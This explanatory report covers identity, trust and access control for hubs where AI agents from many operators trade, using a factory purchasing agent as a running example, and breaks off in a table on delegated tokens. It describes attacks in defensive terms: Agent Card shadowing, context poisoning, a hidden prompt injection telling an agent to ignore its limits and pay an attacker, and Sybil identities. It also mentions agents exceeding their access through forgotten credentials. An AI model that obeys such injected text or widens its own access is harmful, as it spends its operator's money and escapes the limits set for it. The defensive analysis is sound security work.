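# Trust and access control for networks of AI agents

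## What does a hub for AI agents do, and why does it need trust mechanisms?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and acts on someone's behalf. It may exchange messages with other agents and use tools such as databases, calendars or payment services. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A hub is a service through which agents of many operators register, find one another and exchange messages. Whoever runs the hub also sets and enforces the network's rules.

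Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent may spend up to 2,000 dollars without asking an employee. The factory needs ventilation filters, its usual supplier has run out, and the agent asks for quotes through a hub. Four agents it has never dealt with reply, each claiming to represent a supplier, and one of the quotes is a third below the others. The purchasing agent has to decide which of the four to believe, how much to tell them about the factory's needs, and whether to pay a deposit. The company bears the loss if the agent chooses badly, but the agent may do all this in a few seconds, before anyone at the company has read any of the messages.

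Trust mechanisms are tools that help with those decisions by checking who an agent is, limiting what it can do, spotting odd behaviour, recording past conduct, and removing agents that do harm. A hub is a convenient place for them because so much passes through it. This also means that the hub's owner can learn a lot about everyone on the network, and a failure at the hub can hurt them all at once.

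### How agents reach one another

The purchasing agent can contact a supplier's agent directly if it already has the address. This works for companies that have traded for years, but not for finding new suppliers. To find those, the agent can use a registry, which lists which agents exist, who operates them and how to reach them. The purchasing agent looks up filter suppliers, picks a few and writes to them itself, so the registry's owner learns about the search but does not see the conversation that follows. A hub also relays the messages, so its owner, unlike the owner of a plain registry, can block harmful ones. The hub's owner can also read the messages unless the agents encrypt them.

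Agents from different makers need a common format for these exchanges, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, says version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. The protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that businesses want a shared standard so they can avoid building a custom connection for every pair of agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says that over 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains and finance. Both claims come from the protocol's host, and the number of backers doesn't measure how often agents with no prior contact use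 A2A to do business.

The central document in A2A is the Agent Card, a published file that gives an agent's name, abilities, address and authentication method. When the purchasing agent finds a supplier's card, it reads which kind of login the supplier requires, obtains the credential through a separate channel, and sends its request. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a "task" with an identification number, which then moves through states such as working, input required and completed. The finished quote comes back attached to the task. The purchasing agent sees only the card, the messages and the state of the task, not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. This lets firms cooperate without exposing their internals, but it also means a buyer cannot inspect the agent it is buying from.

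A2A covers communication between agents. They can use it alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Jones (2026) describes as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) imagine a restaurant's agent that collects quotes from supplier agents over A2A, reads the restaurant's stock records over MCP, and uses further protocols for the checkout. MCP is widely used, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits.

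### What the protocols leave undecided

Under the A2A specification, a server must authenticate every request, but each agent's own policy determines what the caller may do after that. The specification lists possible bases for this decision, such as the user's identity, a role in an organisation or membership of a project, but requires none of them. Two suppliers can therefore both fully comply with A2A even if one shows its order book to any caller with a valid login and the other shows it to nobody.

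A2A also leaves open how to find agents. Its discovery guide lists a fixed location on the operator's web domain, a registry, and direct configuration as ways to obtain a card, but leaves registration outside the protocol. In the second part of his guide, from September 2026, Ghumare still lists the lack of a standard registry among A2A's gaps. He also lists the lack of shared meanings for the skills that cards advertise, which means that "industrial filters" on two cards may refer to quite different goods.

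The operator writes the card, and signing it is optional. Ghumare relays two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work meant for the real agent goes to the impostor. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions and sample prompts, which the client's software then feeds to its own model. Even an honest card only lists what the supplier offers, and doesn't show the purchasing agent whether previous customers received their filters.

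MCP doesn't close these gaps. The announcement of its July 2026 version promised authorisation closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let a person sign in to one website with an account from another, or give an app limited access to a mailbox (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Better authorisation helps the factory control which of its own systems the purchasing agent can open, but something other than MCP has to check whether a filter supplier is honest.

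### EigenFlux, one hub design

One candidate is EigenFlux, an open-source framework that lets agents broadcast and communicate on a shared network. Its maker, Phronesis AI, also runs a public hub on it. The description of how it works comes from the company's own documentation and a series of its essays, which end with an invitation to sign up.

In *Why Agents Need a Hub*, Phronesis starts from the fact that agents cannot see each other. One agent may hold exactly what another needs, and neither will ever find out. A message ought to travel only when both sender and receiver gain from it, and to know that in advance, something in the network must see what every agent offers and what every agent wants. Phronesis therefore puts a hub in the middle and gives it three basic operations:

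- **Publish.** An agent tells the hub what information or goods it has and on what terms it will share them. It addresses nobody in particular, and it can withdraw the notice later.
- **Profile.** An agent gives the hub a standing description of what it is and what it cares about. Phronesis prefers this to a search query because a query only finds what the agent already knew to ask for.
- **Push.** When the hub finds a match, it delivers the information at once.

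The factory's profile would state that it buys ventilation filters, four suppliers would publish their stock, and the hub would match them. Once matched, two agents can write to each other directly, although their messages still cross the hub's servers. Phronesis calls for profiles detailed enough for the hub to recognise what would change an agent's decisions. Such profiles would contain information that a business normally keeps private, and a competitor who obtained the factory's profile could learn its plans.

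The essays describe more than the software contains. According to the project's README, the page that introduces the code, EigenFlux already has email login, publishing, a feed matched to each agent's profile, and a score-based feedback system. A language model processes each published item, writes a summary, picks keywords and rates the quality. The roadmap lists a reputation system for the sources of broadcasts, a toolkit for customising hubs, and a modular architecture as upcoming work. The README isn't entirely consistent, since its explanation of how the network operates already includes a reputation system that maintains the quality of information.

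The gap is wider for identity. In *Keeping the Hub Honest*, Phronesis describes a layer in which agents present their operators' real-world credentials and the hub has them checked. The README's feature list includes only the email login, with an optional one-time code sent to the mailbox. Read literally, this means the default setting does not verify that the person who types an address controls it. The essays are therefore useful as a worked-out design, but they provide little evidence of a running trust system.

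### The hub's jobs and the threats behind them

A hub that wants to make the factory's purchase reasonably safe has five jobs, and each answers a different threat.

| Job of the hub | Threat | What could go wrong with the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: establish which agent is writing and who operates it | Impersonation | A fraudster copies a well-known supplier's Agent Card and puts in a different address |
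| Access rules: limit what each agent may do | Excess permission | The purchasing agent holds a login that can spend 50,000 dollars, though its errands never need more than 2,000 |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | Compromised or colluding agents | One seller runs three of the four supplier agents and inflates their quotes so that the fourth looks cheap |
| Reputation: keep and share a record of past conduct | Unreliable strangers | A genuine firm takes deposits and delivers two months late |
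| Reporting and blocking | Abuse | A rejected supplier's agent goes on sending payment demands to every buyer on the hub |

Doing one of these jobs well gives little protection against the other threats. The late supplier in the fourth row would pass any identity check, and Phronesis acknowledges that a verified provider of financial data is not automatically trustworthy. But the other jobs depend on identity. A bad record, or a penalty from the graded scale that Phronesis proposes, has little effect if the agent's operator can register again under a new name five minutes later. Phronesis therefore proposes tying each agent to its operator, so that a verified agent is backed by a company with a bank account and a reputation to lose.

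### Why agents are harder to police than people

Operators of websites with human users have been doing the same five jobs for decades. Much of their practice also applies to hubs for AI agents, but some of it depends on facts about people that aren't true of software.

Posing as a thousand customers takes a person real effort, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent for the price of the computing, each with its own name and writing style. A Sybil attack is when one party creates many identities to gain influence that it would not have with one. *Keeping the Hub Honest* describes a financial example in which a group of accounts publishes five market analyses that seem independent but all point to the same wrong price, and an agent that reads them grows more confident with each. In the factory's case, five glowing references for the cheap supplier may all come from the supplier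 itself.

Speed makes this worse. Agents build a false report into their own analysis and publish the result, and other agents do the same with that, possibly before any person has noticed the original. Phronesis concludes that the main defence cannot be staff reviewing individual messages. Software has to make the first pass, while people write the policies and handle disputes and appeals. This is reasonable, but automated filters also block innocent parties, as Phronesis notes. A supplier that a filter wrongly cuts off could miss a day's orders before anyone reads its appeal.

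The third difference, which has no close counterpart among human users, is that a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by writing text that looks like data to the people who set up the agent but works as an instruction on the model. For example, a supplier's quote might contain a line in white letters on a white background telling the reader to ignore earlier limits and send the deposit to a certain account. A human buyer would not see the line, but the purchasing agent might read it and pay.

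Such a line can be hidden in many places, including an Agent Card, where it arrives before the two agents have exchanged any messages. It can also target the hub. Phronesis considers the manipulation of a hub's matching and governance the most distinctive threat to an agent network. The threat is a practical one in EigenFlux, where a language model rates the quality of what agents publish, so every publisher can put text in front of that model. Phronesis proposes cleaning untrusted content before delivery and keeping data strictly separate from instructions. It also counts injections that resemble ordinary information among the hardest problems for current AI to detect. The essay contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or how much the defences help.

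Prompt injection also undermines one of Phronesis's own arguments. *Why Agents Need a Hub* argues for push on the grounds that an agent has no limited attention to protect and "cannot be overwhelmed, only overbilled". But if a message can take control of the agent that reads it, each extra message from a stranger adds a security risk as well as a cost. This risk is also a reason to put firm limits outside the model. If the factory's payment service refuses to pay out more than 2,000 dollars in total, an injected instruction can waste at most that amount, however persuasive it is. A limit of 2,000 dollars per payment would protect the factory less, because an attacker could request several payments.

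### The cryptographic tools

Hubs can build a good part of these defences from standard cryptography. A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one comma in the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a good modern hash function. The purchasing agent can keep the hash of a contract and later use it to check that a supplier's copy is identical.

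A **public-key signature** uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

To sign an Agent Card in A2A, the operator first puts its contents into a standard order and removes needless spaces, so that the same card always yields the same string of characters. The operator then signs that string and attaches the signature. The purchasing agent puts the card it received into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If an attacker has altered the address in the card along the way, the check fails. However, the signature's header may specify where to fetch the public key, so an impostor can write a new card in a supplier's name, sign it with his own key,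 point to that key and pass the check. Ghumare therefore treats the card's integrity and the operator's identity as separate problems. After verifying the signature, the buyer still has to decide whether to do business with the organisation behind the key.

A **certificate** narrows that gap. It is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular name. On the web the name is usually a domain, and A2A recommends that clients check the server's certificate when they connect. The factory can then confirm that it has reached the domain it intended, but the check does not expose a fraudster who has registered a domain one letter away from the real supplier's.

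**End-to-end encryption** scrambles a message so that only the sender and the final receiver can read it. Ordinary web encryption, which A2A requires for production systems, protects each connection separately, so a message sent through a hub is encrypted on the way in and out but readable at the hub itself. With end-to-end encryption, the hub can't read the content, but it can still read the metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when, how often and how large the messages were.

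A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the factory's bank has signed a credential stating that the purchasing agent's budget is 2,000 dollars. The agent could prove to a supplier that its budget covers a quote of 1,400 dollars without revealing the full amount, which matters if the price is still negotiable.

A **trusted hardware enclave** is a sealed area in a computer's processor where programs can work on data that the machine's owner is not supposed to read. The processor can issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program running in the enclave. A hub could scan messages for fraud inside an enclave, and its users could compare the hash with the published code to check that the program does only that. They would then be relying on the chip's manufacturer, and on nobody having found a way to break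 into the enclave.

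## How can a hub tell which agent it is dealing with, and who answers for it?

Suppose one of the four agents that answered the factory introduces itself as the sales agent of Northfield Filters, an imaginary supplier. That introduction contains several claims, and a hub has to test each of them differently:

- **Key:** the party on the line holds a particular private key.
- **Operator:** this key belongs to Northfield Filters.
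- **Software:** the agent is running a particular program, model and configuration.
- **Conduct:** the agent behaves well, for instance by delivering the filters it has sold.

A fraudster can hold a valid key of his own. Northfield's real agent may run on an untested model, and an agent whose software an auditor has approved may still take deposits for filters that its operator doesn't have. Identity methods can verify an agent's key, can often verify its operator, and give partial evidence about its software, but they don't support claims about its conduct.

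### Proving control of a key

The basic test is challenge and response:

1. When Northfield joins the hub, it creates a key pair and gives the hub the public key. The private key stays with Northfield.
2. Each time the agent connects, the hub sends it a nonce, which is a long random number that the hub has never used before.
3. The agent signs the nonce together with the hub's address and returns the signature.
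4. The hub checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent.

Someone who recorded yesterday's reply can't use it today, because today's nonce is different. The signed reply also needs to include the hub's address. Otherwise, a dishonest service that Northfield's agent contacts could open its own connection to the hub, pass the hub's nonce to the agent, and use the signed reply to log in as Northfield.

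A correct reply shows that the other side can use the key at this moment, but not who the other side is. A fraudster who registers his own key under the name "Northfield Filters" will therefore pass every time.

### Tying the key to a domain: the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) links an agent's keys to a domain name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe a payment agent that has to wire 50,000 dollars to a supplier's invoicing agent. An ordinary web certificate would not protect it against an impostor with a look-alike domain. Under their design, Northfield would register its agent as follows:

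1. Northfield sends a registration authority the agent's domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent accepts requests, and a public key.
2. The registration authority issues a random code, and Northfield places it in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of names) or at a set location on its web server. If the authority finds the code there, Northfield controls the domain. Web certificate authorities already use this automated test.
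3. The authority obtains two certificates. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary server certificate for the domain, unless Northfield brings one. A private certificate authority issues an identity certificate that covers the domain and the version number together, since the rules for public authorities don't allow names of that form.
4. The authority enters the registration in an append-only log, where later alterations would show.
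5. Northfield installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that point to its log entry.

The registration authority never handles the agent's private keys, so a break-in there would not expose them.

When the factory's purchasing agent connects, it first validates the server certificate, as a web browser would. It then follows the DNS record to the log entry, checks that the certificate matches the one in that entry, and reads the registration's status, which can be active, deprecated, revoked or expired. Northfield's agent can ask for the buyer's identity certificate during the same connection, so each side authenticates the other. A hub could run these checks when an agent joins and repeat them at intervals, or leave them to its members.

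The draft grades the result by how much the caller has checked. The certificate alone counts as bronze. A caller that also compares the certificate's hash with a signed DNS record reaches silver, and one that consults the log as well reaches gold. If the log is unavailable, the caller falls back to the lower checks and records the downgrade. That is sensible for a price enquiry, but a hub that handles large deposits might prefer to wait for the log. An agent can also attach a receipt from the log to its published card, which saves the buyer a query. The receipt proves that the registration took place, but not that it hasn't been revoked since.

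Even a gold check only proves which domain an agent belongs to, so an impostor with a look-alike domain can register an agent there and pass. The factory is safe if it already knows Northfield's real domain, for example from an old invoice. If the two firms have never dealt with each other, the factory needs evidence about the company behind the domain, which ANS doesn't require.

One way to supply it is a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for an organisation under the international standard ISO 17442. The ANS registration form has an optional field for one. An LEI stays the same when a company changes its domain, so a reputation service could use it to gather the records of all Northfield's agents. But LEIs are public, so anybody can copy Northfield's code into a form. Either someone has to check that the applicant represents the company, or the company has to present a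 verifiable LEI, which is a signed credential containing the code.

It is harder to tell who answers for an agent when a platform runs it for a customer. In ANS, the provider number identifies whoever controls the domain. If Northfield rents its sales agent from a software company that registers the agent under the company's own domain, the number identifies the software company. The LEI field can name Northfield, and Courtney and colleagues suggest that Northfield also sign a credential authorising the platform to register on its behalf. Without that credential, a buyer with a complaint has to rely on the platform's word that Northfield is the customer.

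### Identifiers and credentials: AgentDID

If a domain expires, somebody else can register it. An operator can instead create its own decentralised identifier (DID) and publish a short document that lists the matching public keys. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a prototype that keeps these identifiers on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent has an operational key for everyday signing, while a separate administrative key controls changes to the document. A thief who takes the operational key from a running agent therefore can't replace the keys on record.

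A DID alone supports only the claim about the key, since a fraudster can create one as easily as Northfield can. AgentDID supports the other claims with verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by issuers who have examined the agent. An issuer first confirms who controls the agent, for example through a trusted registry. To check which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some models can leave in their text. The issuer also sends test queries to the agent's tools and may record benchmark scores.

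To authenticate, the agent signs the verifier's nonce together with its credentials. The verifier fetches the agent's DID document, verifies the signature and the nonce, and checks that every credential refers to this agent, hasn't expired, and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own list of trusted issuers. This list brings back much of the central authority that DIDs were meant to remove, because somebody has to decide which issuers to trust. On a hub, that would probably be the hub's owner.

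Credentials describe an agent as it was when the issuer looked at it, so Xu and colleagues add two checks at the time of contact. In the readiness probe, the agent has to summarise a new piece of text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results, which exposes an agent that has lost part of it. The paper includes a proof that forging either result is practically impossible, but the proof defines readiness by outward behaviour, so an agent that secretly forwards the probe to a more capable system would pass. The context check can only cover text that both sides hold, so it would not detect a change in Northfield's private instructions to its agent.

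The prototype ran on a test version of Ethereum. In 100 trial registrations, creating an identity took 15.37 seconds, and it would have cost about 0.88 dollars at the main network's average prices for the year to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain and the network. With both extra checks, the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, and this hardly changed as the number of pairs of agents tested at once rose from one to fifty. That stability is encouraging, but fifty pairs is a small test for a paper about managing the identities of millions of agents.

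### Tying the key to hardware: the Drake draft

As a defence against Sybil attacks, Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes to make identities scarce by linking them to physical chips. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a key that the manufacturer has certified and that should never leave the chip. The draft's May 2026 revision describes enrolment in detail:

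1. The agent's software reads the manufacturer's certificate from the chip, has the chip create a second key for signing, and sends both the certificate and the new public key to a registrar.
2. The registrar checks that the certificate leads back to a recognised manufacturer.
3. The registrar hashes the chip's built-in public key and asks the central registry whether this chip already backs another identity. If it does, enrolment stops.
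4. The registrar encrypts a secret in such a way that only this chip can recover it, and only if the new signing key is in the same chip.
5. The agent returns the secret, and the registrar creates the identity.

A security token such as a YubiKey can take the chip's place. The draft sorts identities into five tiers. The top two are "sovereign", for a physical TPM, and "portable", for a token. Secure enclaves and the virtual TPMs of rented cloud machines fall in the middle, and the lowest tier is "declared", for a key in ordinary software. The October 2026 revision separates two benefits of hardware. A key that no one can extract is hard to steal, and a chip that can back only one identity makes it expensive to create many. A virtual TPM may offer the first benefit but not the second, because whoever runs the cloud machines can create as many virtual TPMs as they like.

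The scheme handles keys well but deliberately makes identifying the operator optional. Drake writes that the system accommodates human operators without requiring them, and the record need not include a contact address for one. A hub could therefore know that it is dealing with the same chip as last month and still have nobody to bill. The factory may want its deposit back, so it would need a company credential as well as the hardware identity.

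Scarcity also restrains large operators much less than small fraudsters. A firm with 5,000 servers may already own 5,000 security chips, while a hobbyist has one or two and would find large numbers of fake identities expensive.

### Tying the operator to the software: BAID

None of the methods so far shows which software is running at the moment of the deal. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, address this with BAID, short for Binding Agent ID. They compute the identity itself as a hash:

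BAID = H(program ‖ H(configuration) ‖ user ‖ salt)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins items end to end. "Program" is a cryptographic commitment to the agent's code, which fixes the code without revealing it. The configuration can include a hash of the model's weights, the prompt template, and the policies on tools and safety. "User" is a person or institution that has gone through an identity check, and the salt is a random number that makes the other inputs harder for outsiders to guess. If Northfield changes a single line of the prompt template, the resulting hash no longer matches.

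Agents need updates, so each new version gets a commitment computed from the previous commitment, a digest of the change, and the operator's signature. An auditor can follow this chain back to see when each change took place. The agent proves at startup that it has loaded the registered code and configuration. While running, it keeps a log and periodically produces evidence that its outputs came from that configuration. In a dispute, the other side can demand a stronger proof about a specific exchange.

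BAID uses zero-knowledge proofs for this, and they are slow to generate. In a prototype with three styles of agent, generating a proof took roughly 39 to 48 seconds, whether it covered one step or a chain of 32, while checking it took about 67 to 75 milliseconds. The amount of data affected generation time more than the number of steps did. When Zhang and colleagues increased the data in the last step from 1 to 16 kilobytes (only a few pages of text), generation time rose from about 45–52 seconds to about 180–190 seconds, while checking stayed just under 70 milliseconds. According to the paper, a full proof of every step of a model's reasoning takes too much computation for routine use. The test also measured only the proofs, not a complete system that gathers the evidence.

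Another obstacle is that many operators rent their model from a company that doesn't publish the weights, so they can't hash them. BAID could record the model's name instead, but the proof would then depend on trusting the model company.

The table sets out how far each method gets beyond showing control of a key.

| Method | Evidence about the operator | Evidence about the software |
|---|---|---|
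| Challenge and response | None | None |
| ANS | Control of a domain, and the company's identity if someone checks it separately | The version that the operator declared |
| AgentDID | Whatever trusted issuers have confirmed | Model and tools as an issuer once tested them, and whether the agent responds now |
| Drake's registry | An optional contact address | None |
| BAID | A user who has passed an identity check | A match with the registered program and configuration whenever the agent proves it |

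The table has no column for the claim about conduct because every entry would be "none". A BAID proof can remain valid even when a prompt injection against the agent succeeds, since the attack changes neither the code nor the configuration. AgentDID's benchmark scores measure skill, and a skilled agent can still cheat. Drake puts hardware-backed identities in his top tier, but he acknowledges that the conduct of a new one is unknown. He argues that a software-only agent with years of good behaviour on record deserves more trust.

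### Copies, silent changes, stolen keys and sub-agents

**Copied agents.** If someone copies Northfield's agent together with its private key, both the original and the copy pass every challenge. Keeping the key in a chip prevents this kind of copying, although a copy elsewhere can still pass if it can get the original machine to sign for it. Northfield may also run fifty honest copies to serve its customers. An ANS name identifies a domain and a version, so all fifty can appear under the same name. The shared name is fine for working out who owes the factory a refund, but less helpful if the hub wants to stop only one malfunctioning copy. A hub can handle both cases if it records the operator, the agent and the running copy separately, and applies limits on things like free trials or votes to the operator as a whole.

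**A changed model or prompt.** Northfield's agent might pass an audit in March and switch to a cheaper model in June. ANS requires a new version number and a new identity certificate for every change to the software, and its developer toolkit is meant to reduce this to a single command. But the operator still has to report the change, because the system's monitors compare the agent's DNS records and published card with the log, and a new model behind the same card alters neither. Courtney and colleagues say their mechanisms prove which version was declared, and they list proofs about the running software as future work. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* reports that ANS detects whether an agent's code remains unchanged, which is a stronger claim than the draft supports.

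BAID would catch the switch at the next startup if the configuration includes a hash of the model. An attestation from a hardware enclave could do the same for an agent that runs inside one. For a rented model, a hub can send test questions and compare the answers with earlier ones, but a model's answers vary anyway, so a small change could go unnoticed.

**Stolen keys.** A thief who has Northfield's private key can pass a challenge-and-response check as Northfield. The remedy is to cancel the old key and register a new one, and the damage depends on how quickly verifiers learn of the change. The ANS draft sets a target of under five minutes for a revoked identity certificate to show up as revoked. In AgentDID, the operator uses the administrative key to replace the stolen one on the blockchain. But the prototype keeps fetched documents in memory to save time, so a verifier with an old copy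 could go on accepting the thief for a while. AgentDID's listed checks cover a credential's expiry date but not whether the issuer cancelled it early.

Thieves also steal access tokens, the short-lived passes an agent receives after authenticating. In the hardware tiers, Drake requires each token to come with fresh proof that the sender holds the matching key, so a token copied from a log file is useless. This doesn't stop malicious software on Northfield's own machine from using the chip to sign. The draft acknowledges this and leaves the problem to other security tools.

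**Short-lived sub-agents.** Suppose the purchasing agent starts forty helpers, each of which searches one catalogue and then stops. Registering them one at a time at AgentDID's measured rates would take about ten minutes and cost about 35 dollars. A BAID startup proof could take longer than a helper's whole run. It makes more sense for the purchasing agent to create a fresh key for each helper and sign a credential that names the key, the task and an expiry time a few minutes away. The hub then checks the helper's key against the purchasing agent's signature, and the purchasing agent's identity against the factory's registration. The factory remains responsible for all forty. The hub should also limit how many helpers each parent agent can have, since an attacker who takes over one parent could otherwise sign credentials for thousands of helpers.

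### Should agents have to carry an ID?

Chan and colleagues (2024) make the general case for IDs in *IDs for AI Systems*. They want IDs to help when a user can't verify whether a system has a certain safety certification, an investigator doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, or nobody knows whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Their IDs belong to individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and give the people who deal with that instance access to the relevant records. They compare this to aviation, where an ID identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. They consider IDs most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, for example when it makes payments or contacts real people.

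The factory's purchase falls within that range. If a supplier's agent takes a deposit and disappears, an ID that leads to a company lets the factory take legal action against that company and lets the hub exclude it as an operator. Neither is possible if the ID leads only to another piece of software.

An obvious objection is that the checks take too long, adding thirteen seconds to an exchange that would otherwise take two. A hub can reduce the delay by checking an agent thoroughly once and relying on quick challenges for the rest of the day, but it will then take longer to notice if the agent changes. The objection is therefore strongest for brief contacts between strangers, where there is also least to lose.

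Surveillance is the more serious worry. Many agents act for people, and if someone's agent shows the same permanent identifier to a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a recruitment site, the three can compare their records and learn a good deal about its owner. Drake still chooses identifiable agents over pseudonymous ones, on the grounds that the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as dignity and free speech, don't apply to machines. The draft offers some protection by requiring registrars to delete their logs of issued tokens within 24 hours and by letting an agent prove its hardware tier without revealing its identifier. The ANS draft leaves the privacy of searches to the services that run them, and the AgentDID paper lists privacy as future work. Pseudonymous credentials could reduce the conflict between accountability and privacy by letting an agent prove that someone has checked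 its operator without naming the operator to everyone.

The remaining objection concerns small operators. A private person who wants an agent to do the household shopping can't normally get an LEI, and a two-person workshop may not want to pay for audits and certificates. The drafts try to keep the minimum requirements low. ANS asks only for a domain, a version, an address and a key, and Drake's "declared" tier needs no special hardware. But this helps little if important buyers demand more, and Drake's example is a financial service that accepts only the top two tiers. Company credentials also aren't evidence of good conduct, so a hub that demands them for every contact would shut out honest newcomers for a modest gain in safety. It could instead let anyone with a key ask for prices and require a confirmed legal identity from agents that take deposits. Chan and colleagues similarly tie the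 need for IDs to what a system can do.

### Drafts and running systems

ANS is further along than the other agent-specific schemes here. Biometric Update reports that the Linux Foundation has taken it on as a project, with support for both DIDs and LEIs. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* offers a version of the registration authority and log that developers can run themselves, along with software kits in several programming languages. According to the same page, the published specifications are drafts under active development, and applications still have to decide what an agent may do. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a working registry, based on ANS, where people can search for agents and operators can add their own. GoDaddy sells domain names and employs the ANS draft's lead author, so it has a commercial interest in agent identities that depend on domains.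 A running registry shows that registration works in practice, but it is weaker evidence that strangers' agents check these identities before they pay each other.

The April 2026 text of ANS was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can make such a submission, it lapses after six months unless renewed, and it carries no IETF endorsement. Drake's October 2026 revision is also an individual submission and aims at "experimental" status, whereas Drake's April revision aimed at the standards track. As of May, the registrar that Drake's company runs was in beta with just over 20 test identities. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a simpler document in which an automated web client states its identity, purpose, expected request rate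 and keys. Two of them work at Cloudflare and one at Amazon, which both run large parts of the web's infrastructure, but their proposal is also a draft. AgentDID and BAID are research prototypes.

LEIs are the exception, because banks and companies already use them to identify one another. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, has set up a scheme for verifiable LEIs. A hub can use these to check that a company exists and that a particular person or key is authorized to act for it. The hub still needs something else to link the company to a particular agent, such as a credential that the company signs for the agent's key.

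## How does a hub decide what an agent may do, and enforce it?

After a hub confirms that the purchasing agent belongs to the factory, it must decide what the agent may do. Granting too many permissions is risky even if nobody attacks. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an agent with a broad goal may try many routes to it, use unexpected tools, or pick up forgotten credentials that widen its access.

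### Roles, attributes and capability tokens

Under **role-based** access control, an administrator gives each role a set of permissions and then assigns roles to agents. The factory's agent might have the role "buyer", which allows it to request quotes and place orders. Roles are easy to set up and audit, but their permissions are the same in all circumstances, so a "buyer" could order 1,000 dollars' worth of filters or 50,000 dollars' worth of copper. The administrator can add a filter-buying role with a 2,000-dollar limit, but each such distinction makes the list of roles longer.

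**Attribute-based** rules compare facts about the agent, the action, the resource and the circumstances. For example, one rule can let any agent pay a deposit if its budget covers the amount and the payee has a confirmed legal identity. The rule works for thousands of agents, but only if the facts are right. If payees could mark their own identities as confirmed, the identity condition would be useless.

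A **capability token** is a signed file that gives the agent carrying it a specific permission, such as "may request quotes for ventilation filters until 15:00". The service that receives it checks the signature and the terms, and doesn't need to know the factory's roles. To make copied tokens harder to use, NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the agent to prove it holds a matching private key, much as Drake's hardware tiers do.

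A hub can combine the three. It might use roles to decide which services an agent can see, attribute rules to decide whether to allow a particular request, and a short-lived token to carry the decision to the service.

### One request from start to finish

An enforcement point is software that every request must pass through, such as a gateway in front of the payment service. It queries a decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns "allow" or "refuse". *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) adds a place where administrators write policies and a service that gathers the facts needed for each decision. Because these parts are separate, many gateways can share one set of rules.

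The factory's policy for its purchasing agent could be this short:

1. Refuse anything that no other rule allows.
2. Allow requests for ventilation filter quotes to any registered supplier.
3. Allow a deposit on ventilation filters if the payee has a confirmed legal identity, and if this payment plus all earlier payments this month comes to at most 2,000 dollars.

Suppose the agent has spent 300 dollars this month and wants to pay Northfield a deposit of 1,400 dollars.

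1. The agent sends the payment request and its token to the gateway, which holds the request.
2. The gateway verifies the token and passes the agent's identity, the action, the payee and the amount to the decision point.
3. The decision point looks up Northfield's status, which is confirmed, and the month's spending.
4. It adds 300 and 1,400. The total of 1,700 dollars is within the limit, so rule 3 allows the payment.
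5. The gateway releases the money, and the hub logs the request, the facts, the policy version and the result.

An hour later, Northfield's agent offers faster delivery for another 400 dollars, and the purchasing agent agrees. This payment would bring the total to 2,100 dollars, so rule 3 no longer applies and rule 1 blocks it. The gateway returns the reason, and the hub logs the refusal.

If the agent had sent two payments of 1,000 dollars at the same instant, the decision point might have checked both against the original running total of 300 dollars and allowed both. To prevent this, it has to reserve the money in the same step as it approves the payment.

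The log needs protection too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) signs each log entry and includes in it a hash of the previous entry. Its test caught altered entries but not entries missing from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

The factory could also let a person approve payments above the limit. This works for rare cases, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts to someone's phone until the owner accepts one. NIST mentions a possible remedy called "flight plans", which are sets of actions that a person approves in advance.

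### Passing on part of a permission

A helper that searches supplier catalogues needs to ask for quotes but has no reason to pay anybody, so the purchasing agent gives it a narrower token than its own:

| Token | Permitted actions | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
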